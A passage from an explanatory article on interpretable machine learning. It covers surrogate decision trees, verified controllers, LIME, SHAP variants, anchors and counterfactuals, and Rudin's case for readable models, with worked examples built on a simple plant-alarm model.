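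The price is usually some accuracy. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, propose this kind of replacement. At each inner node i, their tree calculates the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

pᵢ(x) = σ(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)

Here x is the input, wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The tree learns from a blend of the true labels and the network's predictions, which are more informative than the labels alone. To explain a decision, a person follows the most probable path and looks at the weights at each node.

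The table compares accuracy, in per cent, for six tasks.

| Task | Source | Black box | Distilled tree | Best tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Craven and Shavlik | 84.5 | 81.8 | 74.6 |
| Promoters in DNA | Craven and Shavlik | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 |
| Protein-coding DNA | Craven and Shavlik | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| Congressional votes | Craven and Shavlik | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
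| Handwritten digits | Frosst and Hinton | 99.21 | 96.76 | 94.45 |
| Letters | Frosst and Hinton | 95.9 | 81.0 | 78.0 |

The distilled tree was more accurate than the directly trained one in every comparison, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. A black box can therefore be useful as a teacher even if it is never deployed, though newer methods for learning readable models straight from data may not need a teacher. On both digits and letters, the distilled tree made more than four times as many mistakes as the networks, despite the small difference in accuracy. It is also harder to read than an ordinary tree, since each node on the digits task uses the whole image instead of testing one feature.

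### Controllers that engineers can verify

A controller, such as one that steers a vehicle, affects which inputs it receives next. If a surrogate learns only from the network's own logs, one small mistake can lead it into a situation the network never encountered, for which the surrogate has no examples.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in an algorithm called VIPER. It lets the current tree control the system, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. After many rounds it keeps the best one. An earlier method, DAGGER, already worked in this way, but VIPER also gives each situation s a weight:

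weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the controller takes action a in situation s and then follows the network, and V(s) is the expected total reward if it follows the network throughout. The weight is large where the worst action would lose a lot of reward, so training favors trees that get those situations right.

An example in the paper shows why counting how often a surrogate agrees with the controller isn't enough to judge the surrogate. A controller starts in the middle of a corridor. The best prize is down a side exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The ideal controller walks left and turns off at the exit. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at the exit but wins nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but collects the slightly smaller prize.

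The weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to play the video game Pong perfectly, while DAGGER's needed 7,967. Smaller trees are easier to verify, and verification was the purpose of the work. For a simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues combined a 31-node tree with the equations of the ball's motion and used a constraint solver to search for any starting position from which the tree could lose. The solver found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. They added a node to correct this, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses.

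The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers could not tell whether it had others. The proof covers only the tree, so it is most useful if the tree controls the system.

A proof also covers only the conditions it assumes. The 2018 proof for cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, covered ten time steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new VIPER trees for the same task and tried to verify three of the best for 200 steps. All three passed the first ten steps and earned nearly the maximum reward, but none could be proved safe for all 200. Two actually failed, one of them from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, a failure that ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed.

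König and colleagues use such failures to repair trees by restarting training from situations shortly before the failure. Their trees were trained directly, not distilled. On a task in which a car must climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a complete safety proof, compared with 46 when the retraining ignored the failures. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average reward fell from 496 to 423.

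Some engineers want to verify the tree and still fly the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for simulated teams of drones on a grid. With five drones, the trees had a fidelity of 97.9%, and a verification program calculated a 0.3% chance of collision per mission from a model based on them. A worst-case bound for the networks adds the chance of disagreement at each step:

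collision risk of the networks ≤ collision risk of the trees + steps × (1 − fidelity)

Over 200 steps, the last term alone is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran 10,000 simulated missions with the networks as well, and found a collision rate of 0.2%. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding, which helps explain why the figures are so similar. But the evidence for the networks' safety therefore comes from simulation, which could easily miss a fault as rare as the one in the cart-pole tree. The results are also only for drones that start at random positions, and a clustered start could be more dangerous.

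Trees that a computer can verify are often too big for a person to follow. The drone trees had about 1,800 internal nodes each, and Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) instead simplify the tree and keep a change only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not dropped unacceptably.

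*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a decision tree of limited depth that matched the 100% success rate of the neural controller it was distilled from. For self-driving cars, the paper suggests leaving perception to a neural network and using a distilled tree as a safety layer for path planning. In a crash like the one in Tempe, such a tree could show investigators which rule had delayed the braking, but not why the perception network kept reclassifying what was in the road.

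## How can a single decision be explained?

An operator facing an alarm wants to know why that alarm sounded, and a decision tree that describes the whole model is of little use for this. The common methods explain a single decision with a score for each feature, a rule, or a change that would have altered the outcome. Most of them run the black box on altered copies of the case, so their explanations depend on which copies they use.

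### LIME: a simple model around one case

A black box that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small surrogate there. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input x as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, and L measures how badly g imitates it on altered copies of x. The function πₓ makes closer copies count for more. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the surrogate short enough to read. In practice g is usually a weighted sum, and the program finds it in five steps:

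1. Describe the input by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts missing.
3. Run the black box on every copy.
4. Give each copy z the weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Pick a handful of parts and fit a weighted sum of them to the black box's outputs. The fitted coefficients are the scores.

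Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Measuring accuracy had not exposed the classifier's reliance on such words, presumably because the test messages had the same pattern.

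The alarm model has only eight possible copies, so we can work out the fit by hand. The terms 0.3a and 0.2b are already linear, so only 0.3ab needs to be approximated. Let p be the weighted share of copies in which a given sign is present. The best linear fit to ab is pa + pb − p², because the remainder, (a − p)(b − p), averages zero when either a or b is held fixed. The scores are therefore 0.3 + 0.3p for pressure, 0.2 + 0.3p for temperature and 0 for the valve.

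If all copies count equally, p is 1/2 and the scores are 0.45 and 0.35. If each absent sign multiplies a copy's weight by one ninth (σ ≈ 0.67 when D² is the number of absent signs), p is 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, and the scores are 0.57 and 0.47. As σ shrinks further, the scores approach 0.6 and 0.5, the figures that occlusion and the gradient gave. Whoever sets σ can therefore shift each score by up to 0.15 without changing the model.

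The problem extends beyond this example. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found that local models can give widely varying importance estimates even for a function of one variable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) likewise argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

A weighted sum may also fit the model badly whatever weights are chosen. When all copies count equally, the fitted sum gives 0.825 for the case it is meant to explain, while the model's score is 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the user the result. That would not help if the explanation used the wrong parts. For example, a list of missing patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

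### SHAP: dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to features in a method called SHAP. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when feature i is added.

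With the all-zero baseline, high pressure raises the alarm model's score from 0.1 to 0.4 if it is added before temperature, and from 0.3 to 0.9 if it is added after. These increases of 0.3 and 0.6 average 0.45. Temperature adds 0.2 or 0.5, an average of 0.35, and the valve never adds anything. Integrated gradients gave the same figures.

The case for Shapley values rests on a proof that no other formula satisfies four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out as follows:

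- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the whole change in output.
- *Symmetry*: interchangeable features get equal scores.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- *Additivity*: the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each.

The alarm model shows why these properties allow only one set of scores. Additivity lets us divide each term of the model's formula separately. Only pressure affects 0.3a, so pressure gets all of it, and temperature likewise gets all of 0.2b. Pressure and temperature play identical parts in 0.3ab, so each gets 0.15. Lundberg and Lee derive the same scoring formula from a slightly different set of properties. One of theirs is *consistency*, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

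LIME with equal weights also gave 0.45 and 0.35, but only because the alarm model has no interaction among three signs. For a score that is 1 when three signs are all present and 0 otherwise, the LIME fit gives each sign 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the output unexplained. The Shapley values are 1/3 each.

The exact calculation needs v for all 2ᴹ sets, which soon becomes impractical. Kernel SHAP instead samples sets and fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does, but gives a set with s features the weight

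(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the fit has to match the model's output exactly at both. Lundberg and Lee prove that these weights recover the Shapley values if the fit uses every set. For models made of decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP calculates exact values much faster.

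### What does it mean not to know a feature?

Most models can't accept an input with gaps, so the software has to fill in the features that aren't in S. An all-zero baseline sets them to zero. SHAP usually fills them from data, in one of two ways. The *interventional* version, also called marginal, draws the missing values from the records without regard to the known features. The *conditional* version draws only from records that match the known features.

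Suppose that pressure and temperature are each high in half of the plant's records, independently, like two coin tosses. The valve is open exactly when the pressure is high, so c is a copy of a. The average score is then 0.425, and v takes these values:

| Known signs (all present) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| a | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.425 | 0.65 |
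| a, b | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| a, c | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| b, c | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| a, b, c | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The columns differ only where the valve is known but the pressure isn't. In the conditional version, an open valve implies that the pressure is high.

In the interventional version, pressure contributes 0.225 if it is added before temperature and 0.3 if it is added after, an average of 0.2625. Temperature contributes 0.175 if it is added before pressure and 0.25 if it is added after, an average of 0.2125. The valve contributes 0.

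In the conditional version, pressure adds 0.225 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.3 in the one where it follows only temperature, and nothing in the three where the valve is already known. Its average over the six orders is 0.125. The valve gets 0.125 by the same reasoning. Temperature adds 0.175 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.25 in the other four, an average of 0.225.

| Version | a (pressure) | b (temperature) | c (valve) | Sum |
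|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero baseline | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Interventional | 0.2625 | 0.2125 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Conditional | 0.125 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.475 |

The conditional version gives credit to a sign the model never uses, and it ranks temperature above pressure. It still satisfies all four axioms, because the dummy axiom applies to v, not the model's formula, and knowing the valve's state changes the conditional v. So the uniqueness proof doesn't show which version is right.

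Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, but to make the calculation practical they assumed that features are independent, which turns it into the interventional version. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional version is correct and should have been the definition. They argue that dropping a feature means intervening on the model's input, which the conditional version confuses with observing the feature. They think later attempts to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages made it worse.

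Sarpong and Commey describe the opposing argument, which Aas, Jullum and Løland made for risk management. The interventional version runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as high pressure with a closed valve. This is harmless for the alarm model, which ignores the valve. But the plant's records contain no such combinations, so the output of a neural network trained on them could be almost anything in those conditions.

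The interventional version seems the better default for checking a model. An engineer who saw the conditional version's score of 0.125 beside the valve might expect a broken valve sensor to affect the alarm, even though it can't. The conditional version is better for finding out how much a reading helps predict the output. Users have to know which version produced the scores, because TreeSHAP offers both, and two engineers can run "SHAP" on the same model and report different results.

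*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that accounts for cause and effect among the inputs. It treats each known input as if someone had set it by hand, then works out how that would affect the others. If high pressure opens the valve, setting the valve by hand does not change the pressure, and the scores match the interventional ones. If opening the valve raises the pressure, the scores match the conditional ones. The two plants would produce identical records, so choosing between these causal explanations requires knowledge of the plant itself.

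### Anchors: a rule with stated limits

Feature scores don't show which other inputs they apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a film review containing "not bad", in which LIME gives "not" a positive score. A reader who expected "not" to have the same effect in "not good" would be wrong.

An anchor is a rule about some of an input's features. When the rule holds, changing the other features almost never changes the model's decision. The rule's *precision* is how often the model gives the original output on altered copies of the input that satisfy the rule, and Ribeiro and colleagues require 95%. Its *coverage* is the share of all altered copies that satisfy the rule, and wider coverage is better.

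The search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision. It stops when there is enough statistical evidence that the rule's precision has reached the required level. To reduce the number of model runs, it concentrates its samples on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart.

With the coin-toss records, the empty rule has a precision of 25%, because the alarm sounds in a quarter of cases. "Pressure high" reaches 50%, and "pressure high and temperature high" reaches 100%, with a coverage of 25%. These figures show that high pressure alone doesn't guarantee an alarm, which the scores could not show. But precision depends on the records. If the temperature sign were present in 96% of them, whatever the pressure, "pressure high" would qualify as an anchor by itself, and the operator would not learn that a normal temperature silences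 the alarm.

Ribeiro and colleagues also explained models made of 400 decision trees. For a model that predicted bad loans, a credit score of 649 or below was enough to anchor the prediction. Another model predicted rearrest, and one of its anchors included being male and black. The researchers concluded that this model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

For images, the altered copies kept the anchored patches and covered the rest with another picture. A network still labelled some of these copies "beagle" with over 90% confidence, although the dog had no legs or appeared to be underwater. Cases near a model's decision boundary may need longer rules, which apply to few other cases.

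### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

Wachter and colleagues propose explaining a decision by telling people what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. In their example, a lender turns down a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the model works.

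The search looks for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the original x but gives a chosen output y′:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and d measures the size of the change. The program solves for x′, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from different random points can produce several counterfactuals for one case.

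The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median distance of feature k from its own median in the data. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if the feature naturally varies a lot. Adding absolute differences, instead of squares, tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanation stays short.

They tested this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. With plain squared distances, the search assigned students fractional and negative values for race. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 fixed that, but one student with a grade average of 2.7 would then have needed 8.4 for an average prediction. With the recommended distance, the same student needed only to raise the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. For both black students in the table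 of examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race.

If a counterfactual changes race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. A smaller change to other features may have been enough to alter the decision.

In the alarm model, removing either high pressure or high temperature silences the alarm. The counterfactual treats the two alike, although most of the scoring methods rank pressure first. An operator who receives both statements learns that this alarm needed both signs. However, the recommended distance fails if high pressure occurs in fewer than half of the records, because its MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it.

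A counterfactual can also describe something impossible. For example, the temperature in a real plant may be unable to fall while the pressure stays high. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent, but they argue that an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactuals without one, for instance to check their records for errors. That defence is reasonable when the user is a loan applicant, but an operator deciding which valve to turn needs to know how turning it will affect the rest of the plant.

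Counterfactuals are even harder to use for images, because the smallest change that alters a classifier's output is often a scatter of tiny pixel changes that people can barely see. Security researchers call this an adversarial perturbation and use it to fool classifiers. It meets the mathematical definition of a counterfactual but explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues advise against relying on counterfactuals for images until researchers can better describe what a realistic image is.

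### Fault detection in a chemical process

*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients on a task much closer to a real alarm. The data came from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers have used as a test case since 1993. It has 41 measurements, 12 controls such as valve positions, and 20 predefined faults. The black box was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which identified the type of fault from the measurements and controls. For each fault, the researchers averaged each method's feature scores over the first 100 samples after the fault began, normalised them, and compared the top features with what they knew of the process.

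SHAP and integrated gradients mostly identified the same features. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied (fault 11), both gave their three highest scores to the reactor temperature, the cooling-water flow and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor. SHAP ranked the reactor temperature first, while integrated gradients ranked the flow first. When the plant lost one of its feeds, both methods identified the valve that controls that feed.

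They differed on four faults. One was fault 8, a random variation in the composition of a feed stream, which the network recognised with 99% accuracy:

| Feature | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor work | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling-water outlet temperature | −0.24 | 2.28 |
| Reactor cooling-water outlet temperature | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Reactor cooling-water flow | 1.62 | 0.85 |

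Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP was more informative here because its top two features deviated more from normal operation. They expect the largest deviations close to the root cause, since the control system absorbs the disturbance farther away.

That argument assumes that the network relied on the readings nearest the cause. The network may instead have learned to recognise fault 8 from the reactor's cooling water, in which case integrated gradients described it better. The comparison measures how well the scores match an engineer's understanding of the plant, so it tests their plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the network. A high score for the reactor's cooling could also mislead operators, because the plant's controllers respond to most disturbances by adjusting the reactor, and the score may reflect that response rather than the fault.

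The paper doesn't give the baseline for integrated gradients or the version of SHAP, either of which could account for some of the difference.

### What to report with the scores

Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature attribution depends on assumptions, and that a score reported without them is incomplete. The table applies their ten-item checklist to the interventional scores for the alarm model.

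| What to report | Alarm model |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the exact output explained | The score, not the yes-or-no alarm |
| 2. What counts as a feature, and any processing for display | Three signs, with positive and negative scores allowed |
| 3. Baseline or reference data | Plant records in which c copies a |
| 4. How the method treats absent features | Interventional |
| 5. The path or the combinations used | All eight combinations |
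| 6. Which axioms hold | Shapley's four |
| 7. Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | None, because the calculation is exact |
| 8. Results of a sanity check | Scores change when the formula's coefficients change |
| 9. Measures of faithfulness and stability | Direct comparison with the formula; repeat runs agree |
| 10. Known failure modes that may apply | a and c always match, so some tested inputs never occur |

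The choice of which output to explain can change the explanation. If we explain the alarm itself (1 if it sounds, 0 if not) instead of the score, using the all-zero baseline, pressure and temperature get 0.5 each, even though pressure has a larger effect on the score.

Sarpong and Commey offer the list to authors and reviewers as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Using it would have exposed the gaps in the chemical-process study, and most items take only a line to fill in. Readers can use the completed list to understand what the scores mean, but they can't use it to check whether the scores are correct.

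### A benchmark with known answers

Checking whether an explanation is correct requires cases with a known answer, which real data rarely provide. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated three artificial datasets with 20 features each, of which only five or six affected the correct label. The label depended on weighted sums of features in the first dataset, on a mixture of sines, squares and products in the second, and mostly on products of pairs in the third. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and compared five attribution methods, including his own, AGOP-IxG. AGOP-IxG multiplies each feature's distance from its average by the gradient, after filtering out directions in which the training gradients are weak.

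For each method, the table shows the rank correlation between its scores and the correct ones (1 is perfect), followed by the percentage of credit it gave to irrelevant features.

| Method | Weighted sums | Mixture | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 / 7% | 0.52 / 24% | 0.53 / 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 / 16% | 0.51 / 41% | 0.47 / 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 25% | 0.40 / 45% | 0.43 / 53% |
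| Input × gradient | 0.52 / 30% | 0.40 / 46% | 0.43 / 54% |
| LIME | 0.70 / 17% | 0.36 / 62% | 0.23 / 63% |

LIME did well when the true function was a weighted sum, the form it fits, and poorly otherwise. On the products task, LIME put 63% of its credit on irrelevant features and SHAP put 50%. Giving every feature the same score would put 70% there, so LIME was only slightly better than no explanation, and SHAP's result is not very reassuring either.

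The ranking of the methods deserves some caution because it may favor AGOP-IxG. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam defined the correct score as the feature's value times the gradient of the true function. AGOP-IxG uses the same kind of product, while Shapley values measure something different, as the alarm example shows.

The correct scores also describe the function that generated the data, not the network that learned from it. On the nonlinear tasks, the networks matched all their training labels, including the random errors, but got only about 85% of new cases right. They had probably learned to use some irrelevant features, which a faithful explanation would credit. Katakam tried to limit this problem by scoring only cases the network classified correctly.

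On two real data sets, about income and credit-card default, Katakam removed the features that each method ranked highest overall and retrained the network. A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. The five methods performed almost equally, with AGOP-IxG last on the income data. On that data set, removing the top 5–10% of features slightly raised accuracy for four of the five methods, from 81.5% to about 82%. Katakam attributes this to correlated features compensating for the removed ones.

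## Can a model be built that needs no separate explanation, and what does that cost?

The alarm model needs no SHAP scores, because anyone can read its four numbers and see that the valve has no effect. Rudin recommends interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow them or so that they match known facts, such as that risk never falls as pressure rises. What counts as readable varies by field. For tables of data, a model with fewer parts is usually easier to read, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Counting parts makes no sense for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

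### Points and rules

A point-scoring system adds up a few whole numbers and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have written hundreds of these by hand, and a program called RiskSLIM now produces them from data. Rudin shows one that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It gives up to two points for the number of prior arrests, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts one for release at 40 or older.

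| Points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A judge can check in seconds that a person released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has two points and a predicted risk of 73.1%.

Finding good points is much harder than using them. The program looks for the points b₁, …, bₚ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero points)

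where xᵢⱼ is feature j of person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person was arrested and −1 if not. The first term penalises bad predictions and the second penalises length. Each bⱼ must be a whole number from −10 to 10, so 20 features allow about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is quicker but tends to cost accuracy. RiskSLIM finds the best or nearly the best points within minutes if the number of features is moderate.

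Rule lists and decision trees involve a similar search, which minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

Older tree programs such as C4.5 and CART choose one split at a time, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would do. A newer program, CORELS, finds a rule list and proves that no other list does better on this measure. On records from Broward County, Florida, it produced a three-rule model in less than a minute. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on that data are similar to those of COMPAS.

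Engineers need to set the penalty λ carefully in safety work. If λ is 0.01, the program keeps a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Suppose a plant's alarm should sound in 1% of logged cases and an engineer sets λ to 0.02. The rule "alarm if pressure and temperature are both high" makes no errors but gets a penalty of 0.02 for its length, while "never alarm" is penalized only 0.01, for the alarms it misses. The program would then correctly prove that "never alarm" is optimal. To avoid this, the engineer has to count a missed alarm as far more than one ordinary error.

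### Sums of curves

Points and rules treat a reading such as blood pressure as a few steps. A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each feature a whole curve and adds up the heights. The version with pairs of features is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is the heat map for features i and j. For a yes-or-no outcome, g usually turns the probability into log odds, so adding 1 to the sum multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

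The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a well-known model of this type from Microsoft Research. Its training program builds each curve from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. The program then looks for pairs of inputs that account for the remaining error, and keeps as many pairs as improve predictions on held-out data. To explain one prediction, a person reads one value off each graph, and these values add up to the model's exact output.

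The alarm model already has this form, with one pair. But even an exact model can mislead someone who reads only part of it. Suppose pressure and temperature are each high in half of the records, independently. Because the program fits single curves first, they capture as much of the interaction as they can. The pressure graph rises by 0.45 and the temperature graph by 0.35. The heat map adds 0.075 when pressure and temperature are both high or both normal, and subtracts 0.075 otherwise. With a constant of 0.025, this gives the same scores as the original formula. But an engineer who looks only at the pressure graph will think that high pressure adds 0.45, when it adds 0.3 at normal temperature and 0.6 at high temperature.

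*Compositional Function Networks* (2025) notes that additive models can also miss patterns that involve more than two features. Suppose an alarm has three switches and should sound when an odd number of them are on, and all eight combinations are equally common. No single switch or pair of switches helps predict the alarm, so an additive model fitted in the standard way predicts a 50% chance every time, while a small decision tree would get every case right.

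### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients.

Neural networks made the best predictions. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.)

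The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, and one linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients.

Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) suggests in lecture slides that they may also have sought help sooner. The rule therefore accurately predicted what happened under existing care. But the hospitals would have used the model to decide who received that care, and any asthmatics sent home as a result would have lost the treatment that had helped keep their death rate low.

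The researchers had little doubt that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but as a single weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive.

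Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 graphs, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and the researchers could delete it or redraw it by hand. Since each graph averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not bias the predictions overall.

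Deleting the asthma graph may not be enough, however, because the model then treats asthma as irrelevant, whereas asthmatics who stay out of hospital face a much higher risk. The records can't show how much higher, because nearly all the asthmatics in them received treatment, and Caruana notes in his slides that collecting the missing data would be unethical. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to choose how much risk the model assigns to asthma.

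The other graphs revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The old program had learned no rule about chest pain, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract on the same work. The heart-rate graph was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found no patients in the data with rates in that range. Hospital staff had apparently recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

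The doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. They would probably have overlooked a dangerous pattern that looked medically sensible. A readable model helps people find errors if they know enough about the subject to recognize them.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched everything the black box computes, it would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the black box. If an explanation is wrong for 10% of cases, the user can't tell which ones.

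This argument works well against surrogates, which try to reproduce a model, but less well against narrower statements. For example, "This alarm would have stayed silent at normal temperature" leaves out most of the model, but it can still be exactly true of a black box, and checking it takes one run.

Her other reasons are more practical. A judge who knows how a risk score works can adjust for facts it omits, such as the seriousness of the current crime. Simple models also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. The three-rule model needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, whereas a form with 130 factors has a 73% chance of containing at least one error if staff mistype 1% of entries. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined bail decisions.

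Readable models can also increase accuracy by helping people find mistakes in the data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and starting again.

Rudin proposes that nobody be allowed to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, since a regulator would not have to decide what counts as equal accuracy. It would also push companies to try building interpretable models, which they have little commercial reason to do now because they can't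 charge much for a model made of three short rules.

### Why an accurate readable model might exist

All of this assumes that readable models can be about as accurate as black boxes. Rudin supports the assumption with the *Rashomon effect*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best:

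R = {f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + margin}

She reasons that limited data cannot single out one model, so the set is often large and varied, and probably includes some simple models. As evidence, she points out that quite different algorithms, such as random forests and neural networks, often perform similarly on the same data.

In the plant records from the SHAP example, the valve is open exactly when the pressure is high. The model 0.1 + 0.3c + 0.2b + 0.3bc, which uses the valve instead of the pressure, therefore matches the original on every record. The two models differ when the valve sticks. Nobody can tell from the data which model is safer, but an engineer who can read both will choose quickly. The existence of equally accurate models is also a problem for anyone explaining a black box, because their explanations can differ.

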